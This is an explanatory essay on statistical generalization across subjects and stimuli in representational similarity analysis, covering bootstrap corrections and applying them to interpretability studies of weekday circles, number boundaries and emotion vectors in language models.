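Each person has an RDM, so a researcher can calculate a variance across people. The same calculation doesn't work across pictures, because a single picture has no RDM and each distance involves two pictures. Schütt and colleagues instead use the item bootstrap. They redraw the pictures with replacement many times and take the variance, across draws, of the difference in performance between the models. In each draw, they leave out the distances between copies of the same picture.

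This omission is necessary because a picture's distance to its own copy is zero in the brain and in every model, so even a bad model would predict it perfectly. For example, suppose the draw is cat, cat, hammer and saw in the four-item network from the first section, using the version that processed "saw" as a verb. Both copies of cat are at distance 4 from hammer and from saw, and hammer is at distance 8 from saw. The animals-and-tools hypothesis predicts that hammer and saw are the closest pair, but they are the farthest apart, and the correlation is −1. Including the zero between the two cats would raise it to 0. In a draw of 40 pictures, about 20 of the 780 pairs on average consist of a picture and its copy.

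The item bootstrap doesn't require a group of subjects, so it also works with a single animal or artificial network. The conclusion then applies to new items in that animal or network, but not to other animals or networks.

Once they have the variance, Schütt and colleagues prefer to use it in a t-test rather than run a percentile test, which checks whether zero lies in the outer tails of the bootstrap results. In their example, five RDMs all correlate positively with a model. No redraw of those five can have a negative average, so the percentile test will be significant at any threshold. A permutation test that flipped the signs of the five correlations would have only 32 arrangements, so its one-sided p-value could not be below 1/32, or about 0.031.

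### Redrawing subjects and items together

A claim about new people and new pictures has to account for the choice of both the people and the pictures in the study. Earlier work did this by redrawing both in every bootstrap sample, but Schütt and colleagues showed that this method counts the noise three times.

In a table with one row per subject, one column per item and nothing but noise in it, redrawing both subjects and items in a bootstrap gives about three times the correct variance for the average. Each subject appears once on average in a bootstrap sample, but the number of appearances has a variance of about 1, so its mean square is about 2. The same is true of each item. If the analyst redraws only the subjects, the weight of each measurement in the average has a variance of about 1, which is correct. If the analyst redraws both, the weight is the product of the two numbers. Its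 mean square is about 2 × 2 = 4, and subtracting the square of its mean, which is 1, leaves a variance of about 3.

Redrawing only subjects counts the noise once, and so does redrawing only items. The variances from the example above would give the following results.

| What the analyst redraws | What the variance contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | subjects + noise | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Items | items + noise | 4 + 1 = 5 |
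| Both | subjects + items + 3 × noise | 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 |
| (True variance) | subjects + items + noise | 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 |

Subtracting the first two results from the third leaves one share of noise: 8 − 2 − 5 = 1. The first two results together contain everything that belongs in the true variance, plus one share of noise too many, so the correct figure is 2 + 5 − 1 = 6. Written as one formula, the correction is

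V = 2(V_subject + V_item) − V_both,

which here gives 2 × (2 + 5) − 8 = 6. The uncorrected standard error would be about 15 percent too large in this example, and up to 73 percent too large if nearly all the variance were noise. An analyst who used it would rarely announce a false winner but would miss many real ones.

All three variances are estimates, so the formula could occasionally give a result that is far too low or even negative. Schütt and colleagues therefore never let the result fall below either of the two single-factor variances or rise above the uncorrected one. A second, smaller correction applies when there are few subjects or items. A bootstrap over N subjects gives, on average, only (N − 1)/N of the true variance, so with five subjects the estimate is a fifth too small.

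### Why cross-validation needs six items

Many models have adjustable parameters, such as the weight given to each feature. If a researcher fits these to the same distances used to compare the models, the most flexible model has an unfair advantage. Cross-validation avoids this by fitting the model on some subjects and stimuli and testing it on others.

A correlation needs several distances, but a test set of two stimuli has only one. Schütt and colleagues treat three stimuli, which have three distances, as the minimum. Since each half of the data must serve once as the test set, the smallest possible experiment has six stimuli. Six stimuli have 15 distances, but the analysis tests the model on only six of them, three in each half. The other nine are between stimuli in different halves, so they are never used for testing.

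Six stimuli are enough for the calculation but provide very little evidence. A model that ranked the three distances at random would get the order right one time in six. Schütt and colleagues use three parts once there are 12 stimuli, four at 24 and five at 40, though they describe these numbers as ad hoc. Even with 40 stimuli in five parts of eight, the model is tested on only 140 of the 780 distances.

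The score also depends on how the stimuli are split into parts, which adds variance unrelated to the experiment. Averaging over every possible split would take too long, so the analyst splits the stimuli at random twice in each bootstrap sample. Let V₁ be the variance of the results from a single split and V₂ the variance of the average of two. V₁ includes all of the variance due to splitting and V₂ includes half of it, so 2V₂ − V₁ removes it.

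### Checking the estimates against known answers

For a more realistic simulation, Schütt and colleagues used AlexNet, a neural network that classifies images. They chose one of its layers to stand in for the brain, gave the network random photographs, averaged the activity of neighboring units to imitate the blocks of tissue in a brain scan, and added noise. The blocks were in different places for each simulated subject. They then tested whether the analysis could identify the chosen layer among 12 candidates. They simulated 100 experiments for each of 3,000 settings, with 5 to 80 subjects and 10 to 160 photographs.

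With at least 20 subjects and 40 photographs, the corrected bootstrap gave accurate standard errors. With fewer than about 40 photographs, the item bootstrap overestimated the variation, which makes a test too cautious. With the corrected two-factor bootstrap, a wrong layer significantly outperformed the right one in only 0.3 percent of simulations. The layers did differ, so this isn't a false positive rate in the usual sense. Schütt and colleagues note that it would be higher if the layers were more alike.

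More subjects, more photographs and more repetitions all made it easier to tell the layers apart. Adding photographs helped most, because in this simulation the results varied more between sets of photographs than between subjects. The same is true in the constructed example, where doubling the number of pictures would reduce the variance from 6 to 3.5. Doubling the number of people would reduce it only to 5, and showing each picture twice as often would reduce it to 5.5 at best. With the original 40 pictures, no number of people or repetitions could bring the variance below 4. If results varied more between people than between sets of pictures, adding people would help more than adding pictures.

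Simulated noise may be simpler than real noise, so Schütt and colleagues also resampled two existing data sets. In one, five people viewed 50 photographs 35 times each during functional magnetic resonance imaging. The researchers calculated an RDM for each of 20 visual regions from all the data and treated it as the true RDM. They then assembled smaller experiments, with 5 to 50 photographs and 2 to 32 scanning runs, and tested whether the analysis could identify the region the data came from. The estimated standard errors approached the true ones as the number of photographs grew. With five people, distinguishing the regions took about 30 photographs and 16 runs. Five people were too few to resample, so this test covers only the choice of photographs.

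The other data set came from calcium imaging, which tracks individual neurons by a fluorescent signal. It covered six visual areas in 91 mice, which had seen 118 natural scenes 50 times each. Here the researchers could vary the number of mice (5 to 15), scenes (10 to 40), neurons (20 to 80) and repetitions (10 to 40). The corrected bootstrap estimated the variation accurately with 40 scenes and slightly overestimated it with fewer, while the uncorrected one overestimated it substantially. However, two random sets of 40 scenes out of 118 share about 14 scenes, so experiments using them differ less than experiments with entirely new scenes would. The corrected bootstrap may therefore look slightly more accurate at 40 scenes than it is.

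A peer reviewer worried that the tests might also miss real differences, because in the simplest simulations they gave far fewer false positives than the permitted 5 percent. Schütt and colleagues replied that those simulations had made the two models exactly equal on the stimuli in the experiment, which left no variation between stimuli for the tests to account for. When the models were equal only on average, the less cautious methods failed. The researchers conceded that another method might still detect more real differences while keeping false positives at 5 percent.

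### Trial-level RSA

Another way to treat stimuli as a sample is to give each one its own score. *Trial-level Representational Similarity Analysis*, which *eLife* published as a reviewed preprint in 2025, proposes this for experiments that show each stimulus only once. Classic RSA computes one correlation per person, whereas trial-level RSA correlates the brain and model RDMs row by row, so a person who saw 114 objects contributes 114 scores. These go into a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each person and each object a random offset. A researcher can then test whether the scores are higher for objects that people later remembered, or whether they rise with a continuous property such as an object's memorability.

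In the verb version of the four-item network, cat's distances to dog, hammer and saw are 3, 4 and 4. The hypothesis predicts 0, 1 and 1, so the correlation for cat's row is 1. Dog's row also gives 1, while hammer and saw each give −0.97. The hypothesis therefore fits the animals and fails for the tools, which the whole-matrix score of −0.30 does not show. But the four row scores average 0.01, not −0.30. One of the *eLife* reviewers raised the possibility that the two methods may be testing different things, in which case a higher score or an additional significant region is not necessarily a gain in sensitivity.

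The evidence that trial-level RSA is more sensitive than classic RSA comes mainly from simulations. With 40 people and 200 stimuli divided between two conditions, both methods gave false positives about 5 percent of the time, but trial-level RSA detected real differences between the conditions more often. It had a particular advantage when the number of usable trials varied from person to person, as it does when the conditions are "remembered" and "forgotten". The classic t-test gives a person with ten forgotten objects the same weight as one with fifty. In real scans of 32 people looking at 114 objects, classic RSA found a significant match in four of 26 brain regions, and trial-level RSA found a match in those four and two more. The two extra matches could be real or false positives, since nobody knows which regions truly match.

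The reviewers of *Trial-level Representational Similarity Analysis* most sharply criticized its first set of simulations, which drew each entry of the brain and model matrices independently. One reviewer pointed out that real entries depend on one another, and that matrices made this way may be impossible to produce from any set of responses. Shuffling individual entries has the same two problems. The reviewer recommended removing the simulations. The revised version keeps them in an appendix and acknowledges that the matrices may be impossible. Its main simulations generate patterns of activity first and compute the matrices from them, which answers the objection for the main results.

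Both reviewers also asked whether the rows could count as independent observations in the regression, since the distance between two objects appears in the rows of both. One accepted that this had not raised the false positive rate in the simulated cases, but saw no justification for assuming that it never would. The revised version adds checks for one brain region, where the regression's errors looked roughly normal and showed no correlation from one trial to the next. Those checks might miss the dependence the reviewers meant, which links every row to every other, not just to its neighbors. In the four-item network, changing only "saw" moved all four row scores, from 0.87 each to 1, 1, −0.97 and −0.97. A random offset for "saw" would account for only one of those changes. The revised paper describes the random offsets as at least a partial solution to the fixed-effect fallacy.

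There was also a disagreement about purpose. The score measures how strongly a region represents the stimuli only if the model RDM is the right one, because anything that lowers the correlation counts as noise. Researchers who compare models don't know which is right, and they usually show each stimulus at least twice to measure the noise directly. The reviewer wrote that a single presentation would be "quite a fatal design flaw" for them. *eLife*'s assessment of *Trial-level Representational Similarity Analysis* called the method potentially useful and accepted the gain in sensitivity, but found it unclear how far it would extend to other kinds of experiment.

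### What the RSA toolbox recommends

Schütt and colleagues built their methods into rsatoolbox, the open-source Python package that van den Bosch and colleagues have since updated. The recommended test depends on what the researcher wants to generalize to.

| The conclusion should hold for | Recommended method | Sample at which the bootstrap was accurate |
|---|---|---|
| The same subjects and stimuli, measured again | t-test or rank test across separate parts of the data | not applicable |
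| New subjects, same stimuli | t-test or rank test across subjects | 20 subjects |
| New stimuli, same subjects | Item bootstrap, then a t-test | 40 stimuli |
| New subjects and new stimuli | Corrected two-factor bootstrap, then a t-test | 20 subjects and 40 stimuli |

Schütt and colleagues recommend measuring distances with a cross-validated version of the Mahalanobis distance. Noise makes even identical responses look different, which inflates ordinary distances. The cross-validated version multiplies two estimates of the same difference from separate scanning runs. Because the noise in the two runs is unrelated, their effects cancel on average. Some of these distances come out negative, which suggests that the true distance is close to zero.

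They also advise against relying on a test of whether a model's correlation with the brain exceeds zero. Most models will pass this test, because stimuli that look very similar tend to be close together in any visual representation. They recommend comparing models with one another and with the noise ceiling, an estimate of how well the true model would do given the noise and the differences between subjects. The toolbox corrects for the number of comparisons.

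For the bootstrap t-tests, the analyst must specify the degrees of freedom, which determine how large a difference must be to count as significant. When the bootstrap covers both subjects and stimuli, the toolbox uses the number of subjects or the number of stimuli, whichever is smaller, minus one. An experiment with 100 people and 8 pictures therefore has 7 degrees of freedom, the same as one with 8 people and 8 pictures.

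## Days of the week and months: complete sets of items

The seven days of the week are a complete set, so a claim about them does not have to generalize to other items. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that several language models arrange the days in a circle, in calendar order, and the twelve months in another. They then changed the models' answers by moving a day or month to a different place on its circle. The complete sets and this intervention make the study one of the stronger cases for drawing conclusions from so few items.

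### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for concepts that a language model represents in at least two dimensions. Many researchers had assumed that a model represents each concept as a single direction in its activation space. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of vectors and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. A penalty during training discourages sums that use many vectors.

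If some activations lie on a circle, two dictionary vectors would be enough to rebuild every point, but the autoencoder would need both almost every time. The penalty makes it cheaper to learn many vectors spread around the circle and use only a few neighboring ones for each point. Neighboring vectors point in similar directions, so a circle should show up as a group of similar vectors. The search had three steps:

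1. Group the dictionary vectors by the similarity of their directions.
2. Rebuild the activations from one group at a time, leaving out inputs that use none of its vectors.
3. Plot the rebuilt activations along their main directions of variation and look for shapes such as circles.

This method gave 1,000 groups in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The researchers looked at about 500 of them and found circles in three, for the days, the months and the years of the 20th century. In the larger Mistral 7B, they looked at about 2,000 of some 2,700 groups and found the days and months again, but no other obviously interesting shapes. They also ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 groups by how hard each was to break down into simpler features. The days ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th.

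### Moving a day around its circle

A model might represent days or months in a circle without using that circle. Engels and colleagues therefore gave three models sums such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They added every number of days from one to seven to each day of the week, and every number of months from one to twelve to each month.

| Model | Correct on weekdays (of 49) | Correct on months (of 144) |
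|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 of the 49 weekday addition problems and 12 of the 144 month problems right. GPT-2 represents both the days and the months in a circle but can't solve these problems, so a circular representation is not enough for a model to calculate with dates.

For the other two models, the researchers fitted a circle to the activations at the word for the day. They then moved the activation from one day's position to another's, such as from Monday's to Thursday's, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average across all prompts. If the model reads the day from the circle, it should now answer as if the question were about Thursday. In early layers, this intervention worked almost as well as replacing the whole layer with activations from a question about Thursday.

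They measured the effect in logits, the scores a model gives to possible next words before converting them to probabilities. In layer 8 of Mistral, using the circle fitted to the prompts left the original answer an average of 2.58 logits below the new one. The plane from the autoencoder search, which they had found without these prompts, still gave a gap of 2.01. That plane worked better than the circle in other layers. In layer 6, it gave a gap of 2.32, while the circle fitted in layer 8 had practically no effect.

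The error bars on these averages are hard to interpret. Engels and colleagues computed them from 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months, treating each as independent, and attributed the smaller error bars for months to the larger number of prompts. But the 294 interventions come from seven days, seven durations and one sentence, and they are closely related, as Mistral's answers show. It got all 14 questions about one or two days right and all seven questions about seven days wrong. The days are a complete set, and the same prompt always produces the same activations. The researchers did sample the wording, but they used only one sentence per task, so the data can't show how much the effect depends on it.

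### How likely is calendar order by chance?

Seven days can be put in 7! = 5,040 orders. A circle has no first day and no preferred direction, so each circular arrangement is counted 7 × 2 = 14 times, and there are only 360 distinct cyclic orders. If the model placed the days on a circle without regard to the calendar, the chance of their being in calendar order would be 1 in 360. In general, n items have (n − 1)!/2 distinct cyclic orders.

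| Set | Items | Distinct cyclic orders | Permutation floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasons | 4 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Days of the week | 7 | 360 | 0.0028 |
| Months | 12 | 19,958,400 | 0.00000005 |

A permutation test for a cycle needs at least six items, which have 60 possible orders, to reach significance at the 5 percent level. The four seasons are also a complete set, but even a perfect circle of them would be weak evidence. If the hypothesis were only that the model separates Saturday and Sunday from the other five days, there would be 21 ways to choose the pair, and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.048.

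In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) averaged the activations for each day over many prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. In all three models, the shortest closed route through the seven averages followed the calendar. They did this to check their method, but it amounts to an item-level test with p = 1/360 for each model. The three p-values can't be multiplied, because the models learned the same seven words from similar text.

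Calendar order alone does not prove that the days form a circle, because seven days along a semicircle would pass the same test, with a large gap between Sunday and Monday. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, Gupta and colleagues found that neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, close to the 51 degrees between neighboring corners of a regular heptagon, so the ring does close. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) also reports that months do not fit a straight line in a pretrained language model.

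The search through hundreds of groups is a more serious objection. If each of the 500 groups inspected in GPT-2 had contained seven randomly arranged items with a familiar cyclic order, there would have been a 75 percent chance of at least one group matching its order. That figure is far too high for the days, since most groups of dictionary vectors have no familiar order to match. For the months, the chance of a random match would be about 0.00014 even with 2,700 attempts. Once the researchers had found the circle in GPT-2, they could predict it in other models. They still had to choose which two of the four main directions to plot, but this allows only six planes, which would raise the p-value for the days to 0.017 at most. Repeating the choice of plane within each shuffle would correct for this more exactly.

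### What the seven days leave open

A set of seven items can include every day of the week, but it doesn't include every sentence that mentions one, every moment in a week, or every concept that repeats.

Using more prompts helps test whether the arrangement of the days depends on one sentence. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day, and replaced that day with each of the other six. In Llama-3.1-8B, the preceding text shifted all seven days together but largely preserved their arrangement. The activations for any one day were scattered over about 0.65 of the ring's radius, but over only 0.23 after the researchers subtracted the common shift. This is good evidence that the arrangement does not depend on one sentence, at least in this model.

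The evidence about times between the days is weaker. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Monday toward Sunday, and concluded that the circle represents time as continuous. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts, but of at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size. When they moved an activation halfway to the next day, the model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. They concluded that the model has seven separate states, not a continuous ring. But the model may still represent some concepts between the days, since Engels and colleagues found "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral. Gupta and colleagues looked mainly at activations for the names of days, which would not show this.

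The interventions also do not show how the model calculates. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines this in Llama-3.1-8B, which also represents weekdays, months and hours as circles. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the intermediate result from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 percent of the time, and it never answered with a month. At the end of the prompt, where the model combines the month and the number, its answer begins to emerge by layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably detect a circle there until layers 22 to 25.

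This is consistent with the interventions, which changed the day at the start of the calculation. The interventions show that the models read the day from the circle, but not that they calculate by rotating it. Engels and colleagues had suggested that the calculation might be based on angles, and they had tested other models.

A claim that language models use circles for cyclic concepts in general is much broader. Its items are concepts, and a study of weekdays and months covers only two. Feucht and colleagues study a third, hours, but the population also includes seasons, compass directions, musical notes and signs of the zodiac. The circle of years in GPT-2 complicates the claim because the years of the 20th century do not repeat, so a concept may not need to be cyclic to form a circle.

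A theory that explains the circles could support the general claim better than a few more examples. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, 2026) observe that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this symmetry produces a circle in models that represent words as vectors, and find that the predictions match large language models. A researcher could check a new concept for the symmetry in text, predict the shape of its representation, and only then look at the model. Each concept would still count as one test, but the prediction would not come from a search through hundreds of groups.

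### Numbers, brackets and tables

Numbers have an order but no complete set, so the choice of items matters again. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, tested whether language models place 9 and 10 unusually far apart because 10 has an extra digit. The study averaged each number's representation over four sentences, for the 17 numbers from 4 to 20, and compared the 136 pairwise distances with two main hypotheses. In the first, distance depends only on the difference between the numbers' logarithms. The second adds a fixed amount for pairs on opposite sides of the boundary between 9 and 10.

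The second hypothesis fitted better in all 106 layers tested across six models, by an average of 0.02 to 0.09 in correlation, depending on the model. With 13 numbers between 70 and 130 and a boundary at 100, the advantage was 0.16 to 0.48. Cacioli also ran item-level Mantel tests with 10,000 shuffles, and all of those at the boundary of 10 were significant at p < 0.001. But, as with the brain recordings, shuffling items cannot show which of two hypotheses fits better. A model with an ordinary number line and no jump at 10 would also give a significant result.

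A more direct test would keep the numbers in order and move the boundary. There are 16 gaps between 17 numbers, so if the true boundary gave the best fit, the p-value would be 1/16, or 0.063. For the 13 larger numbers, it would be 1/12. If both true boundaries gave the best fit and the two tests were independent, the combined probability would be 1/192, or about 0.005. These figures assume that any gap is equally likely to be the largest by chance. This is only roughly true, because the gaps between logarithms shrink as the numbers grow. Cacioli tried one false boundary for each true one, using separate sets of numbers. A boundary at 15 made the fit worse in every model, and one at 150 improved it by only 0.01 to 0.04. This supports a real jump at 10 and 100, but the evidence comes from two boundaries rather than 106 layers.

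Cacioli had registered the hypotheses in advance. Four found support:

- The boundary hypothesis fits better than the purely logarithmic one.
- The boundary explains variance that the logarithms do not.
- Llama 3 shows the same pattern with and without training to follow instructions.
- Some models show the jump without being able to report the difference in digits.

The second of these relies on F-tests that treat the 136 distances as independent, so their p-values are unreliable. A fifth hypothesis, that temperatures would show a similar jump between cold and hot, failed in all six models. Four others could not be tested, mostly because the capable models made almost no mistakes when asked which of two numbers was larger.

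Earlier work found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text as positions along a curve. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, asked how far this finding generalizes. In three smaller models, they studied four tasks: how deeply brackets are nested, how far Python code is indented, the row and column of a table cell, and the size of a number. For each task they collected thousands of activations but analyzed the geometry of only 6 to 15 averages, one for each value.

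The averages for bracket depth and table column lay almost along one dimension. Indentation and table row usually needed more dimensions, and the sizes of numbers needed four or five, with no clear order. Even a nearly one-dimensional result may not reflect order. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, bracket depth 0 was very different from the rest, while depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. If ten of eleven points coincide, one direction explains all the variance, whatever order the depths are in. Some dictionary vectors did respond more strongly as depth increased, so there was some order, but the share of variance explained doesn't measure how much.

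They also used a form of RSA to measure how much each attention head, a component that passes information between words, rearranges the averages. In Qwen3-4B, the heads that rearranged indentation most kept its levels in order, with rank correlations of at least 0.77. But with six levels, 74 of the 720 possible orders give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, so of these heads, the one with the lowest correlation would have a p-value of about 0.10.

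Bassi and Tomar got clearer results from an intervention in Gemma-2-2B. Replacing the three main directions reduced a classifier's accuracy at reading indentation from 93 to 43 percent, while replacing three random directions made no difference. But they measured the classifier's accuracy rather than the model's own answers, so the result shows where the information is but not whether the model uses it.

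They propose that a quantity forms a simple curve if the model can work it out from the current piece of text alone, as with brackets and table columns. They call this tentative because it comes from only four tasks. The tasks cover five quantities if rows and columns are counted separately, and two of the five meet that condition. There are ten ways to choose two out of five, so even a perfect match would have a p-value of 0.10. The match was also imperfect, because indentation and table row lay almost along one dimension in some middle layers of Qwen3-4B.

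## Emotion vectors in six Gemma models: 205,200 stories and 45 rated emotions

There is no complete list of emotions, so a claim about how language models arrange them depends on which emotion words the researcher chose. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) studied how Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents 171 emotions. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) applied the same method to six of Google's Gemma 2 models. Each Gemma model processed 205,200 stories, but the main comparison with human judgment in both studies covers only 45 emotions.

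### From stories to axes

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, or 1,200 stories per emotion. They then gave the stories back to the model and turned its activations into one vector per emotion:

1. Average the activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. Average the results over the 1,200 stories for each emotion, and subtract the mean over all emotions.
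3. Remove the main directions in which activations vary when the model reads emotionally neutral text.

Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which the 171 vectors differ most, then the perpendicular direction along which they differ most, and so on. In Claude, the first component ran roughly from fear to joy, a dimension psychologists call valence. The second ran from serene to outraged or playful, a dimension they call arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues checked this interpretation against human ratings of 45 of the 171 words, published by the psychologists Russell and Mehrabian in 1977. Positions on the first component correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81, and positions on the second correlated with the arousal ratings at 0.66. The researchers call these findings a sanity check and say that even a simple analysis of the words might give a similar structure.

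Sofroniew and colleagues' main results concern the vectors' effect on the model's behavior and don't depend on the 45 ratings. In one experiment, Claude chose one activity from each of the 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities, which gave each activity a preference score. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with that score at 0.71, calculated across the 64 activities rather than the 4,032 choices. They then added 35 of the emotion vectors to the model's activations, one at a time. The vectors that had correlated more with preference also tended to change it more (a correlation of 0.85 across the 35 vectors).

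In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) first repeated the geometric part of the study on one model, the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues had not released their stories, so Hollowell had Claude write a new set of the same size. The correlations were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. None of 5,000 shuffles of the emotion labels reached either value, so both p-values were 1/5,001, or 0.0002, the lowest possible with that many shuffles. Bootstrapping over the 45 emotions gave 95 percent intervals of 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal.

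Because Claude wrote all the stories, the vectors describe how Gemma represents emotion in Claude's fiction. They may also depend heavily on vocabulary, since a bag-of-words baseline, which only counts words, could identify most of the emotions too.

### Story-level and item-level uncertainty

The six-model study covers Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each as a base model and as a version tuned to follow instructions. For each model, Hollowell bootstrapped the stories, taking 1,000 draws of 1,200 stories per emotion. The standard deviation of the arousal correlation was between 0.009 and 0.023. This spread indicates how much the result might change with new stories about the same emotions.

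A transformation by the statistician Ronald Fisher gives an idea of how much it might change with other emotions. For a correlation r across n independent items,

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), which is 1/√42 = 0.154 for 45 emotions. Multiplying by 1 − r² converts this back to the scale of the correlation. At r = 0.5, the standard error is 0.75 × 0.154 = 0.116, and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.24 to 0.69. The formula assumes random sampling from a normal distribution, which nobody claims for emotion words. But for the base 27B model it gives an interval of 0.47 to 0.80, almost the same as the item bootstrap.

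The last column of this table uses the same formula.

| Model | Arousal correlation | Standard deviation from resampling stories | Standard error from 45 emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 0.499 | 0.021 | 0.116 |
| 2B tuned | 0.363 | 0.023 | 0.134 |
| 9B base | 0.577 | 0.009 | 0.103 |
| 9B tuned | 0.554 | 0.011 | 0.107 |
| 27B base | 0.668 | 0.010 | 0.085 |
| 27B tuned | 0.578 | 0.021 | 0.103 |

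The choice of emotions contributes 5 to 11 times as much uncertainty as the choice of stories. For the base 2B model, infinitely many stories would reduce the combined standard error only from 0.118 to 0.116. Hollowell concludes that "the 45 rated emotions, not the story sample, set the limit" on every test against human ratings.

The story bootstrap may understate the uncertainty from the stories, because it treats the 1,200 stories for an emotion as independent although they share 100 topics. Hollowell tested how often an emotion's vector from one half of a model's stories could identify the same emotion in the other half. The success rate was 95 to 97 percent with random halves but 88 to 92 percent when the halves covered different topics, so the topics matter. In the worst case, if the 12 stories on each topic were effectively copies of one another, the standard deviations would be about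 √12, or 3.5, times as large. Even then, each would be smaller than the standard error from the emotions.

Rating more emotions would help much more than adding stories. If people had rated all 171 emotions, √168 would replace √42 in the formula, and the standard error would be exactly half as large. The NRC-VAD lexicon, a large collection of human ratings of English words, already covers 161 of the 171. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study the same 171 emotions in two other models. Hollowell kept the 45 for the main tests to match the original study, and used the lexicon as a check.

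### Comparing models on the same emotions

All six models passed a permutation test for both axes, so there is little doubt that the arousal correlation is above zero. It is harder to establish whether the correlation increases with model size. Hollowell predicted that it would, and set out the test before extracting vectors from the other five models. In the base models, the correlation rose by 0.168 from 2B to 27B, above the 0.15 minimum Hollowell had set for a difference worth reporting.

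The planned test treats the two correlations as independent. On Fisher's scale they are 0.548 and 0.806, a difference of 0.258. Each has a standard error of 0.154, so under that assumption the difference has a standard error of √(2/42) = 0.218. The difference is therefore 1.18 standard errors, which gives p = 0.237.

But the correlations are not independent, because both are computed from the same 45 emotions and ratings. Hollowell therefore also ran a joint bootstrap, which computes both correlations from the same draw of emotions and records the difference. If a draw contains three copies of an emotion that both models misplace on the arousal axis, both correlations will fall, but the difference between them will hardly change. If each model had a separate draw, the three copies could appear in only one of them and lower only that model's correlation, which would look like a difference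 between the models.

If both correlations have the same variance σ² and their sampling errors correlate at ρ, the variance of the difference is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

The joint bootstrap gave p = 0.000011, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.059 instead of 0.218 and implies that ρ is about 0.93. A ρ this high is plausible for these models. Hollowell compared their 171-by-171 tables of similarities between emotions and found agreement above 0.99 (1 means identical) in all nine comparisons.

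The exact p-value of 0.000011 deserves little weight. Counting Hollowell's 2,000 bootstrap draws can't give a p-value that low, so the figure must depend on an assumption about the shape of the distribution. A t distribution with 44 degrees of freedom would give roughly 0.00007, which is still highly significant. Hollowell nevertheless classes the rise as a lead and not a finding, because the joint bootstrap was not part of the original plan.

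Pairing also changes the results for instruction tuning. Averaged over the three sizes, tuning raised the valence correlation by 0.056 and lowered the arousal correlation by 0.083. The tests that assume independence gave p-values of 0.32 for valence and 0.36 for arousal. The joint bootstrap gave 95 percent intervals of 0.030 to 0.091 for the valence increase and 0.045 to 0.129 for the arousal decrease, both excluding zero. Hollowell had predicted that tuning would raise both correlations.

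The comparison between Gemma and Claude in the earlier replication has the same weakness as the planned test. Hollowell noted that Claude's valence correlation of 0.81 lies within the bootstrap interval around Gemma's 0.72, and concluded that sampling variation could explain the gap. That is true if the two models are scored on separate samples of emotions, which makes the gap about one standard error. If pairing the models by emotion reduced the standard error as much here as it did between Gemma models, the gap would be nearly four standard errors. Claude and Gemma may have less in common than two Gemma models do, so the gap could be much lower than four, but calculating it would require Claude's position for each of the 45 emotions.

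### Emotions outside the 45

A paired test removes the sampling error that two models share, but it doesn't add any emotions. Every bootstrap draw still consists of the same 45 words, which Russell and Mehrabian didn't pick at random from all emotion words or from the 171. So Hollowell takes the small p-value to mean that the rise holds across the 45 rated emotions, not that it extends to others.

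Two larger sets of ratings, NRC-VAD and one by Warriner and colleagues, make it possible to check some of the other emotions. The Warriner set covers 126 of the 171 emotions. Hollowell kept the same vectors and axes and changed only the ratings.

| Ratings | Emotions | Rise in arousal correlation, base models | Rise in arousal correlation, tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Mehrabian | 45 | 0.168 | 0.215 |
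| NRC-VAD, same emotions | 45 | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| Warriner, same emotions where available | 42 | 0.160 | 0.207 |
| Warriner, all available | 126 | 0.077 | 0.129 |
| NRC-VAD, all available | 161 | 0.059 | 0.131 |

New raters made little difference when the emotions stayed the same. Adding more emotions cut the rise in the base models by more than half, so the original 45 seem to be unusually favorable to the claim. The joint bootstrap could not have revealed this, because it used only those 45. A smaller rise may still be real, since the rise was positive in both kinds of model with every set of ratings. A paired test with 161 emotions should be nearly twice as precise as one with 45.

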